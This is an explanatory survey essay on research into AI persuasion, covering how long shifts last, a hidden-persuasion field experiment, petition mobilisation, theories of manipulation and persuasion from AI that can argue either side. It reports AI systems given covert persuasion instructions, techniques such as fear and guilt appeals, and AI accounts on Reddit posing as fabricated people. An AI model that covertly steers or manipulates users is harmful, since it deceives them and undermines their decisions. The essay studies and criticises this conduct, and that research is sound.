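True claims have the least advantage over false ones when people know little about the subject, which is when they most need it. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness or tax rule is in much the same position as the participants who were guessing, and those participants followed false arguments as readily as true ones.

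For these listeners, the advantage of true claims has to come from the persuader. An operator can supply part of it by instructing the chatbot to be accurate. The third conspiracy experiment suggests that this instruction makes a chatbot much less effective at misleading people but not much worse at correcting them. But an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out. Even with it, a chatbot arguing for a false conclusion can choose which true facts to mention, and when it did, it raised belief in that conclusion by about 8 points.

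## How long the change lasts and how often it happens in ordinary use

Nearly all the shifts described so far come from ratings that paid participants gave minutes after talking with an AI. AI's influence on a country depends on how often people have such conversations, how far each one moves them, how much of the change lasts, and whether they act on it.

The average shift across all voters is the share who have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, times the average shift among them, times the fraction of that shift that remains on election day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of voters have such a conversation, that it moves them by 10 points on average, and that 40% of the shift remains. The average voter would then move by 0.08 points (0.02 × 10 × 0.4). A more persuasive chatbot that moved people by 15 points would raise this only to 0.12, while reaching 20% of voters instead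 of 2% would raise it to 0.8.

### How fast opinions drift back

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed British policies with AI or with human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The conversations had taken place 5 to 10 months earlier, and for most people about 10. Right after the conversations, AI had moved this group's ratings by 12.9 points and humans had moved them by 7.3. At the follow-up, AI's effect was 1.9 points, and the humans' effect was 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 2.4.

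AI therefore kept about 14% of its effect and the humans kept about 5%. This doesn't show that AI changes minds more durably, because the plausible range for the humans reached 1.9 points, or about a quarter of their original effect. But the result counts against the idea that AI was more persuasive because it gave listeners less chance to argue back. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if that idea were right, AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

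The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people from the AI and human conversations returned at similar rates. The table compares its results with earlier ones.

| Topic of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| American presidential candidates | More than a month | About a third |
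| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Undiminished |
| British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The one-month figures come from people who talked to GPT-4o in the 707-issue experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The social media figure comes from a pilot for the eight-week field experiment described below. The business school MIT Sloan says the effect in the 2024 conspiracy study had not weakened after two months, and that about one in four participants had disavowed their theory after the conversation.

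These studies used different models, questions and participants, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, more than half of the shift in political opinions seems to fade within about a month and most of the rest within a year, but shifts in conspiracy beliefs didn't follow that pattern.

### Why corrections might last longer

One explanation is that the counterevidence Costello and colleagues found so important can remove a person's reason for a belief. Someone who doubts the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave may learn that a horizontal rod held it out. Unless she forgets this, she no longer has that reason. An opinion on housing policy depends on weighing many considerations, and a conversation may only bring a few of them to mind for a while. But facts also seem to drive changes in policy opinions, so giving people facts isn't enough to make a change last, and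 the facts may also have to settle a question the belief depends on.

How long the change lasts could also depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone whom a chatbot persuades to support a tax rise will soon hear the case against it from politicians, newspapers and friends, but most people rarely hear new arguments that the Moon landings were faked. If this explains why some changes last longer, corrections of conspiracy theories that are still in the news should fade faster than corrections of old ones.

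The experiments on the two recent shootings don't establish how long the change lasts, because the follow-up questions were mostly about later events. Costello and colleagues did find that, about a month later, some of the change in people's beliefs about Charlie Kirk's killing seemed to persist and to lower their other conspiracy beliefs. But the overall 3.3-point fall in those other beliefs shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

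A third possibility is that corrections last because they are true. Anyone who looks up the flag afterwards will find that the chatbot was right. Researchers could test this by measuring whether false beliefs from a chatbot last as long. The experimenters who argued for conspiracy theories couldn't measure this because they corrected people within minutes, as they should have.

None of these explanations has much direct support, because the experiments didn't compare a conspiracy theory and a policy using the same chatbot and the same delay. A two-month follow-up is also much shorter than a ten-month one, so corrections may fade later.

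Even when a correction lasts, it may not make someone better at judging new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with AI lowered belief in misinformation but did not build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began making claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users more subtly could add a few lines to the system prompt to have the chatbot slip in an argument whenever a related subject came up.

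In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this would work. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks before the persuasion began, and those who already used another AI could carry over their preferences from it.

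The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Over the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 used the ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Basic income is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation, so the chatbot had many chances to bring it up. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for these chances and add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation. If the subject didn't fit, it was supposed to not mention basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

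Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. By that measure, the hidden arguments shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The hidden arguments' effect only just reached statistical significance, in a test that looked only for movement in the intended direction. The 1% figure could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

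### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. Without these changes, reaching 60% of the group would have taken about 11 more weeks.

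But the fact that 40% of people didn't hear the arguments can't explain a tenfold difference. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on those who did hear the arguments, the researchers divided the average effect, 0.034 SD, by 0.51, which gives 0.068 SD when calculated from unrounded figures. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the arguments.

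An effect of 0.068 SD is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Failing to reach some people therefore halved the effect, while the weakness of what the others received reduced it by a factor of more than five.

The hidden attempts were probably weak partly because they were brief. In a typical one, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which was entirely about basic income. A passing remark also gives the listener little chance to raise an objection and hear it answered.

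Fading may also have contributed. The open conversation took place just before the final questions, but weeks could pass between a hidden argument and the survey. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD among people who'd had an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who'd had one within the previous week. People who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others, so this is only suggestive.

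The models did persuade people in a separate experiment, where a single open conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

It is less clear whether more frequent arguments would have worked. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, a difference of about one conversation is too small to show much about the effect of a chatbot that brings up a subject every day.

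### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group rated the service as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Each drop is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but that is about three times the effect on their opinions, so hidden persuasion would do a company more harm than good.

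However, they didn't detectably lose trust in the service or use it less during the eight weeks. Real users might stay too, especially if switching services is a nuisance.

A more forceful chatbot would probably persuade more people, but they would also notice the persuasion more. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher than an unrelated chat on whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while the hidden arguments raised that rating by only 0.13 SD. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to real messages from the experiment and compared them with the hidden-persuasion replies, using a model that predicts which replies users prefer. The hidden-persuasion replies scored higher in 67% of comparisons.

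### How far the result generalises

Persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because opinions on basic income are relatively soft and the researchers paid people to keep chatting and steered them towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. On their service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise those subjects naturally.

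Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt, while a determined company could also train its model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for years might be less guarded.

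We also don't know how long either effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

The experiment is good evidence that quietly adding an instruction to an ordinary chatbot has little effect on opinions about one issue over two months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a company slanting many answers for years. The researchers point out that a broader slant would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it, since they can send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes.

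### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to vote, donate or sign something, and changing their opinions may be neither enough nor necessary. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

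A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus.

The effects on opinion were modest by comparison, with support for the petitions rising by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. A chatbot version's effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures (0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second).

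When people said a conversation taught them more, it changed their opinions more but didn't make them more likely to sign. The fact-heavy strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the chatbot combine all the strategies.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by prompting supporters to act, without changing many minds.

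The weak correlations are across versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so people who change their minds may still be more likely to act. One experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only eight, so they could also have missed a moderate relationship.

The eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. Much of the effect may therefore have come from spending several minutes thinking about the petition just before deciding whether to sign, more than from any particular argument. The control group had chatted about topics like recycling or antibiotics instead.

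Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the effect on behaviour may not last. In the charity experiment, where Claude raised donations much more than professional canvassers did, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of this second £1 people donated. This matters to a charity that wants regular donors, though it may not matter to one that collects the money straight away.

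### Are fears of AI persuasion overstated?

Simon doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim, because a chatbot first has to get people's attention. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying people to listen. Outside experiments, a chatbot has to compete with everything else people could be doing, and most people haven't asked for a political argument.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI's persuasive power hardly shows up in the world. The best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used an AI chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. That means 17 replies and two or three long conversations for every 1,000 voters contacted. If all 17 moved by 12.9 points, as AI's listeners did in the expert comparison, the average change across the 1,000 would be only 0.2 points.

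Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Polls in key races also underestimated the Democrats by about four points, although successful Republican advertising might have been expected to cause the opposite error. But an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation, and polls miss for many reasons. A four-point error could easily hide a half-point shift towards the Republicans.

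Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures fit Simon's argument about attention. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, which may have been the clumsier ones, and fake social media posts don't test what a chatbot can do in a long private conversation.

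The conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* were fairly sure of their theories and still changed their ratings substantially. This conflicts with one part of Tadepalli's case, his suggestion that people who volunteer for these studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Unwillingness to listen seems to be a bigger obstacle to persuasion than the strength of people's beliefs.

People who fear AI persuasion can reply that even a small effect can change a close election. Suppose four million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000. The result would change if just over 10,000 of the winner's supporters switched sides, which is about one in 400 of all voters. The researchers who ran the field experiment make a similar point about the small effect they found.

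This would be harder for a company than it looks from the arithmetic, because the company would have to push people in the same direction, reach them shortly before the vote, and change their choice of candidate, which is usually more settled than their view of basic income. The experiment's 1% estimate for a hypothetical vote was also too uncertain to rule out no effect. Still, a popular chatbot reaches far more people than any one campaign's text messages, so the possibility deserves attention even if its likely effect is small.

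The other reply is that people increasingly bring political questions to chatbots on their own initiative. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information, and that some chatbots have recommended candidates. In a Pew survey from earlier in 2026, about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

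For now, political questions are a small part of what people ask AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would average one about elections or voting roughly every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of conversations.

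Those percentages could still represent many conversations, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week. The field experiment's researchers think people who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate to choose may be easier to persuade, since they may not have decided. They are also already paying attention to the chatbot, while the campaign's text messages mostly failed to get people's attention.

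## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A father refuses to vaccinate his daughter against measles because he thinks the vaccine causes autism. A health agency's chatbot tells him that researchers have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found autism equally common in both. When he says that a friend's son changed soon after the injection, the chatbot explains that children get the vaccine at about the age when parents start to notice signs of autism. He asks a few more questions and changes his mind.

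Hardly anyone would call this manipulation. But the chatbot could instead have changed his mind by frightening him, posing as a nurse, or leaving out the vaccine's side effects. Philosophers disagree about which of these would be manipulative, and why.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they describe a manipulator as someone who covertly targets and exploits weaknesses in how another person makes decisions. Suppose the chatbot works out from the father's messages that he feels guilty about an illness his daughter once had, and appeals to that guilt in every reply without telling him. On this account, it is manipulating him even if everything it writes is true.

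Susser and his co-authors think the deepest harm is to the father's autonomy, his ability to make his own decisions. Jones and Bergen explain the idea in terms of self-understanding. Someone persuaded rationally knows how and why she changed her mind, while someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played".

However, a lot of manipulation isn't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and emotional blackmail as examples, and neither is usually secret. A chatbot that kept telling the father that the other parents would blame him for an outbreak wouldn't be hiding anything. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also reject the link to autonomy. They argue that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, so anyone who thinks manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

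On another account, manipulation bypasses reason. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Some influence bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness, as it would if the chatbot repeated "safe and effective" until familiarity made the phrase feel true to the father. Other influence works against reason by stirring up emotions or desires that oppose the person's better judgement, as it would if the chatbot described a dying child so vividly that the father stopped thinking.

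But many lies work without bypassing reason. If the chatbot claims to be a nurse who has treated measles, the father may reason perfectly well that nurses know about measles and that he should listen to this one. The chatbot is clearly manipulating him, even though the lie works because he is reasoning.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's account handles this case better. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Someone who has the chatbot pose as a nurse fits this description because they want the father to believe something they know is false. The account also covers open tactics such as a guilt trip, where the manipulator wants the father to feel guiltier than they think he should.

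In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples that refute rival accounts, but he rejects it too. Elsewhere he argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning roughly that the manipulator doesn't choose a method based on how well it shows the listener good reasons.

Carelessness may describe chatbots better than trickery does. As an earlier section explained, researchers made some models more persuasive by having them send whichever draft reply a reward model ranked highest. Nobody has to want the listener to reason badly. If the highest-ranked reply exploits someone's guilt, it's hard to say whose standards it violates, but clearly nobody checked whether it gave the listener a good reason. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulation in terms of the chatbot's output. They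 count text as manipulative if it is likely to change people's minds by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which comes from how a persuader influences someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. They think manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm.

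If the chatbot frightens the father into vaccinating a healthy daughter, the process harms him, but the outcome is good for her. If it persuades him with sound evidence, but his daughter's severely weakened immune system makes this vaccine dangerous, there is outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the similar example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to it.

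El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to the process of persuasion than to its outcomes, partly because outcomes are harder to predict and judge. A chatbot that encourages people to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. Developers can also check what a chatbot writes before releasing the chatbot. The researchers also expect manipulation to produce more bad outcomes, since it leaves people less able to make an informed choice.

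This approach counts failed attempts at manipulation as harmful, which makes sense for testing a product but is broader than the usual meaning of "harmful". A father who laughs off a guilt trip may have a complaint about disrespect, but a minor one.

### Hard cases for chatbots

The table applies the three accounts to five things that the vaccine chatbot might do.

| What the chatbot does | Is it hidden influence that exploits a weakness? | Does it bypass or counter reason? | Does it violate standards the persuader accepts? |
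|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more claims than he can check | Usually not | Yes, if the sheer number sways him | Only if the persuader thinks the number is a bad reason |
| Gives true but one-sided facts | Yes, if he thinks they are balanced | Probably not | Yes, if the persuader thinks the missing facts matter |
| Hides its goal | Only if it also exploits a weakness | No | Not if the persuader thinks the arguments are sound |
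| Plays on his fears | Only if he doesn't notice | Yes, if fear overrides his judgement | Yes, if the persuader thinks the danger is smaller |
| Poses as a nurse | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that arguments in technical language the listener can't understand are closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. The same seems true of making more claims than the listener can examine, even if they are all accurate. But a listener who can reread the conversation and take a week to decide is in a much better position than one who has to decide before the chat ends.

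**One-sided facts.** The measles vaccine occasionally causes a fever high enough to bring on a seizure. If the father asks only about autism, a chatbot that doesn't mention this is answering his question. If he asks about side effects and it mentions only a sore arm, it is misleading him with true statements. People expect a salesman to leave things out, but they may not expect it of a chatbot that seems neutral. The same selection of facts can therefore be fair from a salesman but manipulative from such a chatbot.

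**An undisclosed goal.** The father can probably guess the goal of a health agency's chatbot. He would have more trouble if his everyday assistant slipped in arguments for a sponsor, as the chatbot in the eight-week field experiment did for or against basic income. One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the listener knew about it. Posing as a nurse fails this test completely. Debunking passes fairly well, since telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds barely weakened its effect. This result also suggests that an honest persuader has little to lose by disclosing the goal, which makes hiding it harder to justify.

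**Tailoring to fears.** El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself and regard it as part of good argument. Someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. The father is afraid for his daughter's health, so an accurate description of what measles can do is relevant to him. Telling him that she will probably die if she catches it exploits the same fear with a false claim, since most children recover. Noggle's account is the most helpful here because its test is whether the persuader is trying to cause more fear than they think the danger warrants.

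**Feigned empathy.** A chatbot that writes "I'm a parent too" is lying, but it is less clear whether "I understand how frightening this is" is deceptive. El-Sayed and colleagues say that because AI systems have no emotions, their attempts to build rapport always risk deceiving people. Others may read the sentence as ordinary politeness, like "sorry to hear that" in a letter from a bank. Developers could often leave such sentences out without losing much, since the conspiracy chatbot was about as persuasive with far less warmth.

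### Testing a model for manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured process and outcome separately. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds, or a choice between two fictitious health supplements.

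About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier fund, but was told not to deceive them or invent information. The rest talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was told to use manipulative techniques.

A second language model then searched Gemini's replies about public policy for eight techniques:

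- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

The study found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal, with no instructions to manipulate.

The next table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how many people who initially disagreed with the cards or the chatbot switched sides.

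| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the share of manipulative replies more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate, but it won over only about 3 percentage points more people, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for investments was similar. On health, the manipulative version did clearly better than the other version, which did no better than the cards. Participants found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful on this topic, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its health safeguards made it stick too closely to its instructions.

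People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the sources around them. This doesn't show that fear backfires, since a chatbot may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor predictor of how many people change their minds. This is some evidence against the expectation that process harm leads to outcome harm, although switching sides on a policy isn't necessarily a harm. The experiment also can't show how much manipulation adds to honest persuasion, because both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, and Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires a transparent one.

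The list of eight techniques is also incomplete. A chatbot could overwhelm people with claims, leave out awkward facts and fake sympathy in every reply without using any of the eight.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined what chatbots do when they aren't instructed to persuade. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations, using language models to play both the user and the chatbot, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Of 7,657 chatbot replies, all but three contained at least one of the 40 persuasive techniques the researchers looked for, compared with 63.4% of the 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

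This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. By this standard, giving someone a reason counts as persuasion. Human commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only they made threats. Long replies also have more room for at least one technique, which probably inflates the share of chatbot replies counted as persuasive. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can use a technique without persuading anyone.

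Two of their specific findings are more troubling. On mental health, 53.1% of the chatbots' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and the researchers worry that this could validate harmful beliefs. And when the chatbots did have instructions to persuade, the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Inviting people to reflect is one of the things that make persuasion rational, though a chatbot that stops doing so isn't necessarily manipulating them.

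Tests with simulated users may also overstate how often AI manipulates people. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini to manipulate simulated users, 64.5% of its replies contained manipulative techniques, about twice the rate with real people. Part of that gap may be due to the harsher prompts the researchers could use when no real person would read the replies.

### The Reddit experiment

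Akbulut and colleagues misled their participants about the funds, the supplements and the charities they could give to. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. In the University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, the people the AI tried to persuade didn't know there was a study.

People who post an opinion on the forum award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished summary, describes an experiment in which the researchers' AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, had a language model choose the best, and usually waited about 15 minutes before publishing it.

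The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. This rose to 18% when the AI also had a profile of the post's author, with their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed by another model from their past posts. Replies from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas earned one 9% of the time, and human replies did so about 3% of the time.

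These rates cover only 478 posts, because users later deleted more than half of those the AI had answered. A delta can also mean that someone has reconsidered only one part of an opinion. Still, the small difference between 17% and 18% suggests that profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added almost nothing.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI also posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission, and that the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics commission approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

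Other critics focused on consent and trust. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that study participants must know the risks even when they are low. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

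The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They said the forum's users ask for arguments against their views, a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they also argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real manipulators don't announce themselves. The university considered the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers eventually agreed not to publish.

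Their defence has some merit. Paid volunteers know they are being studied, so laboratory experiments can't fully show how AI persuades people who don't know this. The forum's users had also invited others to try to change their minds, so they knew that people replying would try to persuade them.

But people who agree to hear arguments haven't agreed to every method of persuasion. Someone who hires a fitness coach has asked for pressure, but not for invented medical results. The forum's users had invited arguments from other people, and they may have given extra weight to someone who said he had been through what they were discussing. The researchers' argument for secrecy might justify hiding that an AI wrote the comments, but not the false life stories, which they could have filtered out when they checked each comment.

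### Can a good conclusion excuse manipulation?

Suppose measles is spreading at the daughter's school, and honest evidence hasn't moved her father but a made-up story from a "nurse" would. One answer is that the chatbot should tell the story. El-Sayed and colleagues follow Noggle in treating manipulation as wrong in itself, though other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. The father has a real interest in making up his own mind, but his daughter bears most of the risk and has no say.

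One reason for the opposite answer is that a chatbot has the same conversation with thousands of parents, and some of them will find out how it persuaded them. Those who already suspected health agencies of lying will then have proof. The father may refuse the second dose if he learns how the chatbot got him to accept the first. People who are sincerely wrong about vaccines could use the same excuse, since they too think they are protecting children.

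An emergency could justify a single lie, but this is a weak basis for a chatbot's standing instructions. The excuse also applies only when honest persuasion would fail and manipulation would succeed, and there is little sign that this is common when the conclusion is true. When researchers restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it debunked conspiracy theories about as well as it did without that restriction.

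## Whether to trust an argument from a persuader who could argue either side

Suppose the health agency's chatbot avoids all these methods. It describes real studies accurately, mentions the side effects and never plays on the father's guilt. He finds its argument convincing, but he knows that the same language model, with different instructions, could have written an equally fluent case against the vaccine, and he might have found that convincing too. How much weight should he give to the fact that he is convinced?

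### The sceptical argument

Ari Deller, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) that it may come to count for very little. Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and thinks technical problems in training make it plausible that such AI won't be reliably truthful. That combination would undermine an ordinary way of forming beliefs. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

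1. People accept many conclusions because they have heard a convincing argument for them.
2. This is reasonable as long as true conclusions get convincing arguments more often than false ones do.
3. An AI that is extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful can produce a convincing argument for almost anything.
4. Where such arguments are common, finding one convincing is only weak evidence that its conclusion is true.
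5. Anyone who realises this has less reason to hold the beliefs they formed by listening to arguments.

Philosophers would call the discovery in step 4 an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting your grounds for a belief, without any sign that the belief is false. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* credits the term to John Pollock, who distinguished it from a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a widget that looks blue. If you learn that a blue light is shining on it, you no longer have a good reason to think it's blue, although it may be. Similarly, the father has learned that his being convinced may be a poor guide to the truth, but he has learned nothing against the vaccine.

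Deller expects this kind of defeat to be widespread. It could affect even people who never talk to a chatbot, as another of the encyclopedia's examples helps to show. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He correctly believes it's a barn, but it seems wrong to say he knows it, since he would have believed the same of a fake. Someone who reads a sound argument on a website full of AI-written arguments for every position is a bit like Henry, even if a careful human wrote that argument.

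Deller also thinks such AI would encourage motivated reasoning, because someone who wants to keep a belief could get a convincing defence of it in seconds.

### How much a convincing argument is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a credence in response to evidence, makes the sceptical argument more precise. It starts from the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a ratio:

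odds after = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Suppose a listener gives a claim a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. We can picture this as 1,000 such claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. The rates in the table are invented.

| | Ordinary persuader | Persuader who can argue for almost anything |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing when the claim is true | 90% | 95% |
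| Convincing when the claim is false | 10% | 85% |
| True claims with a convincing argument | 180 | 190 |
| False claims with a convincing argument | 80 | 680 |
| Credence after a convincing argument | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With the ordinary persuader, 180 of the 260 convincing arguments are for true claims, so the listener's credence should rise to 0.69. The second persuader is slightly better at arguing for true claims, but only 190 of its 870 convincing arguments are for true claims, so her credence should hardly change. If she responds as she would to the ordinary persuader, she will be far too confident.

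She could learn more from the second persuader's failures. It fails to find a convincing argument for 10 of the true claims and 120 of the false ones, so if its argument for a claim is unconvincing, her credence in that claim should fall from 0.2 to about 0.08.

Real persuaders seem to fall between the two columns. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, human advisers changed confident people's answers 65% of the time when arguing for truths and 33% of the time when arguing for falsehoods. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%. If changing your answer counts as being convinced, being convinced would raise a credence of 0.2 to 0.33 with a human adviser and to 0.24 with GPT-5, though human advisers and GPT-5 may not really differ. For people who were only guessing, being convinced by GPT-4.5 was no evidence that its answer was right.

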